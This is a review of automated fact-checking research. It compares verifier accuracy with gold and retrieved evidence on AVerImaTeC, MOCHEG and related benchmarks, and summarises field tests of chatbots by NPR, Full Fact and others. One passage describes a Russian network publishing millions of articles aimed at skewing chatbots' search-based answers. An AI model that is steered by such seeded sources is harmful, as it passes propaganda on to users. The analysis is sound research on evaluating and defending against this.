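| Gemma 3 12B | 64 | 52 | 12–15 |
| Qwen 2.5 with LLaVA-Next | 55 | 48 | 8–11 |

The first and last columns measure different things, so although Gemini scores at least 65 points higher in the first, that difference can't be compared with the much smaller gaps on text claims. The retrieved score counts a verdict only if the system found at least 30% of the annotators' evidence, and gold evidence passes that test automatically. A version of the system that could not search scored 2% because its evidence almost never passed, so that score doesn't show how many of its verdicts were correct.

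Always answering "refuted" would score 78% on this test set. With gold evidence, only Gemini beat that, by four points. No model got any of the conflicting claims right.

The baseline often failed to find useful pages. For about 13% of the pictures, reverse image search returned no page older than the claim. Many of the pages it did return were social media posts that the scraper couldn't read, so the system used their titles instead. In one comparison, Gemini wrote questions closer to the annotators' than Gemma did, but found less of the evidence. More of Gemini's questions needed a reverse image search (40% against 32%), and more of those went unanswered (63% against 32%). The models also tended to look for the answer in the picture itself where a human fact-checker would have searched for the picture's source.

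### The 2026 competition and its knowledge store

The organisers of a 2026 competition on AVerImaTeC built a knowledge store to spare teams the cost of searching. Its text comes from two sources, which Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. The larger source follows the method of the text competitions, including searches written from the annotators' questions and answers. The smaller source is a reverse image search on each claim's pictures. A real system could also run the reverse image search, so the smaller source gives less of an unfair advantage than the larger one. The organisers excluded fact-checking sites and pages newer than the claim.

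The text searches for the test claims produced 786,022 URLs, and the scraper extracted usable text from 503,006 of them (64%). The reverse image searches produced 9,717 URLs and 7,814 usable pages, about 22 per claim.

The HUMANE team, which built HerO, found that some entries were empty because the sites required a login, and others held only menus, footers or cookie notices. The team scraped the pages again with Playwright, a tool that operates a real web browser. On the test set, this increased the amount of text from ordinary searches by 24.4% and from reverse image searches by 15.7%. The organisers list better scraping among the competition's main lessons but do not report how many verdicts it corrected.

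Six teams entered the test phase, and the table shows the top five and the baseline. The evidence score is the share of the annotators' evidence that the system found. The final score again counts a verdict only if that share is at least 0.3.

| System | Verdict model | Evidence score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.5369 |
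| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.3466 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.27 | 0.2557 |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.28 | 0.2358 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.17 | 0.1136 |

The winner's score amounts to 192 correct verdicts with adequate evidence out of 352 claims, against 40 for the baseline. The ranking follows the evidence score closely, but this is only weak support for the retrieval view, because the final score depends on the evidence score by design and the teams with the most evidence also used the strongest models.

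The automatic evidence score also agrees poorly with human judgements of the evidence. Team members rated samples of one another's evidence, and their ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence it covered had a correlation of only 0.31 with the automatic score. For HUMANE, which submitted only text, the correlation was 0.06. Raters often thought the evidence didn't need to repeat the claim's image, but the automatic score could penalise leaving it out. Raters also gave AIC CTU's evidence a higher average than ADA-AGGR's (3.84 against 3.5 out of 5), while the automatic score ranked ADA-AGGR higher.

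The wording of the submitted answers also affects the score. Ullrich and Drchal, who built AIC CTU's system, got a final score of 39% on the development claims when they submitted their answers with the questions and 31% without them. The version without questions also dropped the markers that point to images, so wording may not explain the full 8-point difference.

### Right verdicts that earn nothing

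*Take It All*, by Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), reports both plain accuracy and an evidence-conditioned score for ADA-AGGR. On the development claims, the version with Gemini 3 Pro had 90.1% accuracy but an evidence-conditioned score of 44.7%, so about half of its correct verdicts received no credit. The evidence condition probably also accounts for much of the apparent 65-point gap in the 2025 baselines.

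The 90.1% is lower than the 92.8% that always answering "refuted" would score on those claims. Gemini 3 Pro got 94% of the refuted claims right and three of the four supported ones, but only one of the six without enough evidence.

Upravitelev and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that they had trained on AVerImaTeC. The system has three retrievers. One searches for text, one finds images that resemble the claim's picture, and one finds images using the picture, the claim's words and a generated question together. The table gives results on the development claims in percent.

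| Version | Accuracy | Evidence-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| All three retrievers | 71.1 | 33.6 |
| No text search | 58.6 | 17.1 |
| No search by picture alone | 72.4 | 32.5 |
| No search by picture and words together | 44.1 | 11.8 |

Dropping the combined search lowered accuracy by 27 points, twice as much as dropping the text search. Without the combined search, the model answered "not enough evidence" for 69 of the 152 claims, when only six should have received that answer. Missing image evidence can therefore cause the same needless abstentions on claims about pictures as missing text does on AVeriTeC. This result comes from one trained model on a set where abstaining is nearly always wrong, so the drop would probably be smaller on a balanced set.

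Image evidence can also mislead. When the researchers had GPT-4o mini rate how much each kind of evidence helped, it rated retrieved images as helpful on average but sometimes badly misleading. Several of the better systems use images mainly to find text. AIC CTU's system gives its model the text of matching pages without their images, and the fourth-place system, by Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues (2026), used images in the search but based the verdict on text alone.

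### Images as extra evidence for text claims

MOCHEG is a collection of text claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. The claims have no images, but their gold evidence can include images as well as text from the fact-checkers. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tests whether those images help on MOCHEG's 2,442 test claims. It compares four vision-language models given the gold text alone, the gold text with a gold image, and the gold text with the top result of an image search over MOCHEG's 137,621 images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

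| Model | Gold text only | With a gold image | With a retrieved image | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 49.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 59.0 |

A gold image lowered every model's accuracy, and a retrieved image lowered it further. The effect on GPT-4o is too small to be sure of. On a separate set of 1,490 claims, a gold image corrected 51 of its wrong verdicts and made 61 of its correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama's losses of 3.4 and 8.4 points are much less likely to be due to chance.

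The last column counts a claim as correct if the model got it right under any of the conditions. The researchers take it as the potential gain from using images selectively, but it overstates that gain, because a model that merely switched between two answers would also score higher by this count.

Two annotators examined the 112 images that had changed GPT-4o's verdict and judged 80 of them unnecessary, because they repeated the text or were irrelevant. One necessary image was a still from *The Simpsons*, for the claim that Mayor Quimby, while in the Bahamas, announces he has cancelled his trip there. The gold text was about the mayor of Austin, Texas, so only the still could confirm what happens in the episode.

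### Gold against retrieved evidence on MOCHEG

The same researchers built AMUFC, which uses two models. The analyser reads the claim and evidence and writes a short assessment of whether the image is needed. The verifier reads that assessment along with the evidence and gives the verdict. The researchers compared gold evidence with retrieved evidence for several verifiers, this time replacing the text as well as the image. The table shows accuracy in percent on MOCHEG. The last four systems are earlier ones, and their scores come from their original papers.

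| Verifier | Gold | Retrieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL alone | 56.3 | 47.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2-VL with Llama 3.2 Vision as analyser (AMUFC) | 61.2 | 54.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2-VL with Gemini 2.5 Pro as analyser | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision alone | 49.1 | 42.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision with itself as analyser | 56.2 | 51.4 | 4.8 |
| MOCHEG's own baseline | 52.0 | 45.6 | 6.4 |
| LVLM4FV | 53.4 | 45.1 | 8.3 |
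| HGTMFC | 54.1 | 48.6 | 5.5 |
| MetaSumPerceiver | 55.6 | 48.6 | 7.0 |

Most of these gaps are between 5 and 9 points, smaller than the 14 to 22 that Usmanova and colleagues found on text collections. They account for far fewer errors than remain with gold evidence. Even the best verifier in the table gets 39% of claims wrong when given the annotators' text and image, and GPT-4o got 36% wrong with the text alone.

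The retrieved image seems to cause only part of the gap, and how much depends on the model. With gold text held fixed, replacing the gold image with a retrieved one lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 1.6 points and Llama's by 5.0, compared with full gaps of 8.6 and 6.8 points. The comparison is rough because the researchers trained the verifiers on MOCHEG for the second test and seem to have used them without that training in the first.

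The analyser adds no evidence, yet it raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 4.9 points with gold evidence and by 6.9 with retrieved evidence. Little of this gain comes from avoiding bad images, since deleting the images that an analyser had judged unnecessary raised accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.5 points. The analyser's written assessment probably helps in other ways. Qwen2-VL alone answered "refuted" too often, and with the analyser it got 457 supported claims right instead of 205. Part of the gap between gold and retrieved evidence therefore depends on how well the verifier uses the evidence it receives, as it does for text.

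The gold text may also make the verifiers look better than they are. For the claim that Marquette University threatened to withdraw a student's admission over a pro-Trump video, one gold sentence reads "The pro-Trump post was not at issue." That is a fact-checker's finding, so no search could have found it before the fact-checker investigated.

### Recent claims and web evidence

MOCHEG's searches run over a fixed collection, so the researchers also built WebFC from 621 claims that PolitiFact checked between January 2024 and September 2025. For each claim, they searched Google for ten pages and one image, and had GPT-4o mini summarise each page in a paragraph. They dropped claims with more than eight unreadable pages, removed fact-checking sites, and kept only pages older than PolitiFact's article. This left 2,365 pieces of evidence, fewer than four per claim on average.

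These filters are looser than AVerImaTeC's because they allow pages published between the claim and the fact-check. They also remove claims for which scraping almost completely failed, which are some of the hardest.

The researchers compared AMUFC on WebFC with DEFAME, which searches for both text and images. Both systems received the same evidence and used Llama 4 Scout as the verifier.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
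|---|---|---|
| AMUFC | 66.2% | 0.338 |
| DEFAME | 47.8% | 0.307 |

The systems are 18 points apart in accuracy but only 3 in macro-F1. Since accuracy is a weighted average of the labels' F1 scores, AMUFC must have an F1 of at least 0.66 on one label. If there are three labels, the F1 scores of the other two can add up to no more than about 0.35. AMUFC's lead probably comes mostly from predicting the most common label more often. WebFC has no gold condition, so it can't be used to measure the gap.

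### Trained verifiers with no gap at all

*MEVER* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares gold and retrieved evidence on four datasets. AIChartClaim and ChartCheck contain claims about charts, MR2 contains claims that can have their own pictures, and the fourth is MOCHEG. The evidence always came from a fixed collection. The researchers trained their system, also called MEVER, on each dataset, but gave GPT-4o only five examples. The table gives macro-F1 in percent and the recall of MEVER's retriever, which supplied the retrieved evidence for both systems.

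| Collection | Recall, top three | MEVER, gold | MEVER, retrieved | GPT-4o, gold | GPT-4o, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIChartClaim | 76.1 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 51.0 | 41.7 |
| ChartCheck | 68.0 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| MOCHEG | 40.1 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| MR2 | 13.1 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 68.7 | 63.7 |

MEVER did about as well with retrieved evidence as with gold, as did most of the other trained verifiers in the test. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that MEVER handles difficult retrieval well. But the trained verifiers may barely use the evidence. On MR2, MEVER scored higher with retrieved evidence than with gold, even though the search found only 13% of the gold evidence. A verifier trained on thousands of posts may learn what false ones tend to look like, so that the pages it is given matter little. A claim-only condition would settle this, but the comparison doesn't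 include one.

Half the claims in AIChartClaim are true and half are false, so guessing scores about 50. The search missed the right chart for about a quarter of the claims. If MEVER had guessed on those and done as well as usual on the rest, its score would have dropped by roughly 5 points, but it didn't drop at all. The test set has only about 240 claims, so chance could hide a loss of that size.

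GPT-4o had a gap of 4 to 9 points on three of the collections, but on ChartCheck it scored 6 points higher with retrieved evidence. Results for the same system also vary between papers. MOCHEG's own baseline has a macro-F1 gap of 6.2 points in the AMUFC comparison and 0.1 in Zhang and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues used a different retriever, which could explain a different score with retrieved evidence. But the scores with gold evidence also differ, 50.0 against 45.6, so differences in training or set-up can change scores by nearly as much as the gap.

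### Whether images widen the gap

When images are only extra evidence for a text claim, they don't seem to widen the gap much. On MOCHEG, a bad image lowers a strong model's score by a point or two, and the whole gap is smaller than on most text collections.

Claims about a picture are probably different, because the deciding fact is often where the picture came from, which is usually found by reverse image search. That search found nothing old enough for about one picture in eight, and for many of the rest, the results are on social media sites that block scrapers. Ranking the pages better can't fix either problem, so images seem to change the cause of the gap, at least in part. Their effect on its size is unknown, because no test has compared the same verifier's plain accuracy with gold and retrieved evidence on such claims. Ullrich and Drchal used live image search but did not run their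 system without it.

The cheapest step would be to give the leading competition systems' verifiers the annotators' evidence for the 352 test claims, and report plain and balanced accuracy next to the scores with retrieved evidence. That would measure the gap but not explain it. For an explanation, researchers would need to vary the two kinds of evidence separately:

| | Gold evidence on the picture's origin | Retrieved evidence on the picture's origin |
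|---|---|---|
| **Gold evidence on the text** | Upper limit for the verifier | Loss from image search alone |
| **Retrieved evidence on the text** | Loss from text search alone | The system as people would use it |

A fifth condition, with only the claim and its picture, would show how much the model already knew or could guess. The claims should be newer than the model's training data, include altered and generated pictures, and have far more than 49 supported examples. Claims like the one about Harris, where the text alone gives away the verdict, would need separate treatment, because the model can get them right even when the image search fails.

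To test whether images widen the gap, the researchers would also need text-only claims from the same fact-checkers and period. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between the two gaps would take 300 to 400 claims of each kind if, on a quarter of the claims, the model is right with web evidence or gold evidence, but not both. If gold evidence on the picture's origin removed most of the loss on image claims, image search and scraping would need improvement. If the loss remained, the verifier would be failing to combine facts it already had, such as a photograph's date of 2016 and a death in 2009.

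## What the gap means for using automated fact-checking on misinformation

People already use language models to check claims. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to verify what they were seeing. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Grok misidentified old footage from Khartoum. Google says its AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of most of its searches, have 2.5 billion users a month. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites that number as a reason to test such tools independently. These products search the web and answer from what they find, so they face the same evidence gap as the AVeriTeC systems, but without a knowledge store. How much the gap matters depends on who acts on the verdict.

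### Three ways to use a verifier

The simplest use is to give verdicts directly to the public. The best argument for this is that people who doubt a post and don't ask a chatbot rarely turn to a professional fact-check. They will probably use a search engine or not check at all. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, says he now prefers to start with chatbots and similar tools on subjects outside his expertise. Sometimes the only page refuting a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the tool found and summarised it. Human fact-checkers also make mistakes. PolitiFact reported an apparent error in Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok, about physics traditionally being the first award at the Nobel ceremony. Caulfield argues in his newsletter that Grokipedia was correct.

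A more cautious use is to assist human fact-checkers. The software picks out posts worth checking, gathers evidence and perhaps drafts a verdict, and a person decides what to publish. Full Fact uses language models to help its own staff, according to its *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*. The best argument for this approach is that errors do less harm. A fact-checker who sees that the retrieved pages don't support the draft verdict loses a few minutes, and the pages may be useful even when the verdict is wrong. But the number of published checks still depends on the number of fact-checkers.

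The third option is to restrict the software to claims that professionals have already checked. This avoids most of the evidence gap because someone has already found the evidence. Readers can also open the original article and judge it for themselves. The models' high scores with PolitiFact summaries in DeVerna and colleagues' study support this option, even though the models were mostly looking up answers. However, software restricted in this way can't check new claims.

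### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform runs a verifier over 10,000 posts, of which 500 (5%) are false. If the verifier is right 87% of the time on both true and false posts, it flags 435 of the false posts and 1,235 of the 9,500 true ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right. If it is right 70% of the time, it flags 350 false posts and 2,850 true ones, and about one flag in nine is right.

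The two verifiers are 17 points apart, which is within the 14 to 22 points that Usmanova and colleagues gained from gold evidence. In this example, the platform catches 85 fewer false posts with the weaker verifier and wrongly flags 1,615 more true ones, so nearly all the extra errors affect people who posted something true. Closing the gap would help a lot, but even the better verifier wrongly flags almost three true posts for every false post it catches.

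The general formula is

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of posts that are false, s is the share of false posts the verifier flags and f is the share of true posts it flags. With p at 5% and s at 87%, f has to fall to 4.6% before half the flags are right, and to about 0.5% before nine in ten are. Recent models are probably a long way from that on hard claims. At the rates GPT-5.4 managed in the side test on PolitiFact claims, where f was 34%, it would flag 455 false posts and 3,230 true ones. Ordinary posts should be easier, since PolitiFact mostly checks statements that someone had reason to doubt, but f would have to be far lower.

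The same flags are much more useful to human fact-checkers, who don't have to publish anything about the flagged posts that turn out to be true. A team with time to check 100 posts will find about 5 false ones by choosing at random, 11 by choosing from the weaker verifier's flags and 26 from the stronger verifier's.

Matching posts to existing fact-checks gives a different balance. Suppose 80 of the 500 false posts repeat a claim that someone has already checked, about the share that an early version of Putta and colleagues' ClaimCheck found for AVeriTeC claims. Suppose also that the matching software links one true post in 1,000 to an article about something else. The table compares this with the two verifiers and adds a version in which the software makes ten times as many wrong matches.

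| System | False posts flagged, of 500 | True posts flagged, of 9,500 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, 87% right | 435 | 1,235 | 26% |
| Verifier, 70% right | 350 | 2,850 | 11% |
| Matching, 1 wrong match in 1,000 | 80 | about 10 | 89% |
| Matching, 1 wrong match in 100 | 80 | 95 | 46% |

Matching misses 420 of the 500 false posts, but its flags can be reliable enough to show to the public if few matches are wrong. The rate of wrong matches used here is invented, and a platform would have to measure its own rate on its own posts.

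### What happened when people tested the products

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested whether popular chatbots and search engines would repeat foreign propaganda. For each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo sometimes put above the links.

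An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, accurately analysed its premise or sourcing, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. When a leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge a story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This test is generous to search engines, because one good link is enough even if nobody clicks on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries failed more often, but Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually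 didn't.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers gave useful context. A more serious limit is that every story was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show how often these tools reject true stories, which is the rate that matters most in the example of 10,000 posts. Fifteen stories is also a small sample.

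Full Fact's results are less encouraging. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Of the 33, 27 concerned a picture or a video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so the error rate is unknown.

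The companies disputed the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used its programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Sending links may well have affected the answers, since a model that can't open a link has only the question to work with. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google did this after Full Fact contacted it, when the web presumably contained more coverage of those claims, including Full Fact's own articles. The retest therefore doesn't show how Gemini's website would have answered at the time of Full Fact's test.

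Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tracked how answers change over time by putting the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, and staff scored the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation behind the sensitive questions. The more common problems were that models presented old information as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Staff also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Asking each question only once, as NPR did, can't reveal such inconsistencies.

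The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well AI search tools identify sources, rather than how well they reach verdicts. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes the test. The center's researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to the German broadcaster DW, they answered 60% of the queries incorrectly, with Perplexity wrong on 37% and Grok on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in 15 answers and never declined to answer.

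### Where the results agree and conflict

NPR found chatbots better than search engines, while the Tow Center found them much worse. Differences between the tasks explain most of this. The Tow Center's researchers deliberately chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, which gave Google a strong advantage. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers. A chatbot may find a dozen reports that Russia shelled a monastery without being able to identify which newspaper printed a particular paragraph. The tools the Tow Center tested were also more than a year older than those NPR tested.

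Error rates differ because researchers count different things. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged assistants' answers about the news and counted problems with sources against them. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, Copilot in 37%, ChatGPT in 36% and Perplexity in 30% (Tech Brew, 2025). Most of Gemini's issues were with attribution, which was wrong or missing in 72% of its answers. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. NPR judged only the gist and central facts of each story, so an answer could pass NPR's test and fail the others.

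NPR and Full Fact probably got conflicting results because of timing and images. NPR's stories were up to seven months old, and NPR asked about them in words. Full Fact asked mostly about pictures and videos, before publishing the article that would help settle the question.

Several of these tests suggest that chatbots seldom admit they can't answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports how this changed for ten leading tools as they gained web search. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. If all the other answers were correct, the tools went from 51% right to 65% right. A plain accuracy score would show this 14-point improvement but not the rise in repeated falsehoods.

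### Why new claims are the hardest

When a false story first appears, a search for its wording finds mostly copies of the story, so the verifier reads several pages that agree with each other. Usually nobody has published a refutation yet, as with the claim about sharks and COVID-19 vaccines. The model's training data doesn't help either, because it predates the event.

Grok's mistake about a fire in Glasgow in March 2026 fits this pattern. Someone posted a video of the fire on X with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and Grok told users that it showed firefighters in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok also insisted a real photograph of the fire was AI-generated. In Full Fact's own test, ChatGPT went further, matching the video to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted in October 2024 and giving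 a street name.

Propagandists can also fill the gap deliberately. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and it aimed more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade readers directly. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Those sites may have misled Claude, or they may dominate the results on subjects that few others cover.

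Language may make the problem worse. When asked in English how many people had signed a petition for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed, and Copilot cited a site from a network of 13 fake news sites. The English and Mandarin answers came from different chatbots, so language may not explain the difference. Stanford HAI audited six chatbots on news from six of the BBC's regional services and found that they relied mostly on English-language sources, even for news in other languages. They cited English Wikipedia most, which is a poor source for local events from the same morning.

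Full Fact's second round of questions suggests what one good page can do. After it published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture or a miscaptioned Green Party video answered correctly, and some answers on other claims cited Full Fact's article. But Full Fact also lists five claims on which a model repeated its mistake. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. The comparison has no control group, and other news coverage will have appeared in the meantime. Still, the results give some support to both sides of the debate about the evidence gap, since many answers were corrected after a new page appeared and others remained wrong.

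This also changes how leakage should be judged. A published fact-check in the search results spoils a test, but it is what the tool should find when someone asks about a month-old rumour. A tool's accuracy therefore probably rises as a claim ages, and an average over claims of all ages will not show how it performs in the first day or two, when a false story may be spreading fastest.

### What readers do with a verdict

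None of these field tests measured what people believed after reading the answers. DeVerna and colleagues studied that in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), a randomised experiment in which participants judged political headlines with or without fact-checks from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but participants who saw its output were no better on average at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did help.

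The fact-checks did harm when ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, which made people believe it less, and when it was unsure about a false headline, which made people believe it more. Among participants given a choice, those who chose to see the fact-checks were more likely to share both true and false headlines, though they may have differed from those who chose not to.

The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, without the web searches and citations of current chatbots, so its average result may not hold today, but the specific harms are harder to dismiss. In the example of 10,000 posts, the better verifier wrongly flags 1,235 true posts, and each flag could lower belief in something true. Abstaining may also do harm if readers take "not enough information" as a hint that the claim could be true.

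There is little later evidence. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) studied people who had been corrected on social media and found no detectable reduction in their misleading posts afterward. Readers might respond differently from the people who post false claims.

Where a caveat appears in an answer probably matters too. NPR's researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally. The answer began by attributing the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph. Wack thinks a caveat is better than none, but doubts that one so far down does much for a reader who has just scrolled through the false story.

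### What to measure before launch

An organisation that wants to deploy such a system can't rely on its AVeriTeC score, which depends on a knowledge store and on how well the evidence matches the annotators'. It needs to measure accuracy on recent claims with live search, using the same product its users will see. The companies' objections to Full Fact's method are a good reason to test that exact product. The most informative test would put the same claims to the system on the day they appear, a week later and a month later. Annotators could then assemble gold evidence for each date, using only pages that existed by then. The difference between the system's accuracy with gold evidence and with its own search results would be the evidence gap at each age.

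An evaluation needs to count errors separately for true and false posts, with enough of each. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 true posts. Estimating a detection rate of 87% to within five points takes about 175 false ones. If 5% of posts are false, a random sample would need about 3,500 posts to include 175 false ones. The true posts should come from the platform's own feed, because the true claims in fact-checking collections are unusually doubtful. The formula above then uses both rates and an estimate of how many posts are false to give the share of flags that would be right.

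The abstention rate should be reported with these figures, because each can look good at the expense of the others. If the 87% verifier withheld its least certain flags, and this removed 1,000 of its 1,235 wrong flags and 135 of its 435 right ones, it would be left with 235 wrong flags and 300 right ones. The share of its flags that were right would rise from 26% to 56%. This works only if the verifier's confidence tracks its accuracy. ChatGPT gave 134 wrong answers but signalled doubt only 15 times, which suggests that in 2025 confidence often didn't track accuracy. Rules that force abstention are not an easy substitute, since those used by Pavlíček and colleagues often removed correct verdicts.

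Testers should check that each cited page exists, supports the sentence citing it, and isn't part of a propaganda network. A Washington University in St. Louis paper cited by NPR found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. On political subjects, testers should also record whether the sources lean to one side, as those of the GPT models did on PolitiFact claims.

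Measuring repeatability takes two tests. Asking the same question every day, as Full Fact does, shows how much the answers change, but some of those changes will be improvements as new evidence appears. Running the verifier several times on the same saved pages shows how much verdicts vary when the evidence stays the same. If they changed as often as in Pavlíček and colleagues' test of identical requests (6.8%), about 680 of 10,000 posts would get a different verdict on a second run. Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, and says the second answer is usually better. A deployer could test whether this is true of its own system.

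Some organizations already publish part of this. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year and promises to publish its results in full. The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on questions about British public services, using more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs drawn from the government's website, and measured their accuracy and how often they abstained. It found that the models performed at broadly similar levels but varied enough from answer to answer to undermine trust. Google's FACTS benchmark covers models from several companies. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the models did much better on search tasks than from memory and scored below 50% on tasks with images. All three projects test answers to questions, so a platform that wants to label posts would still have to measure its own false-alarm rate.
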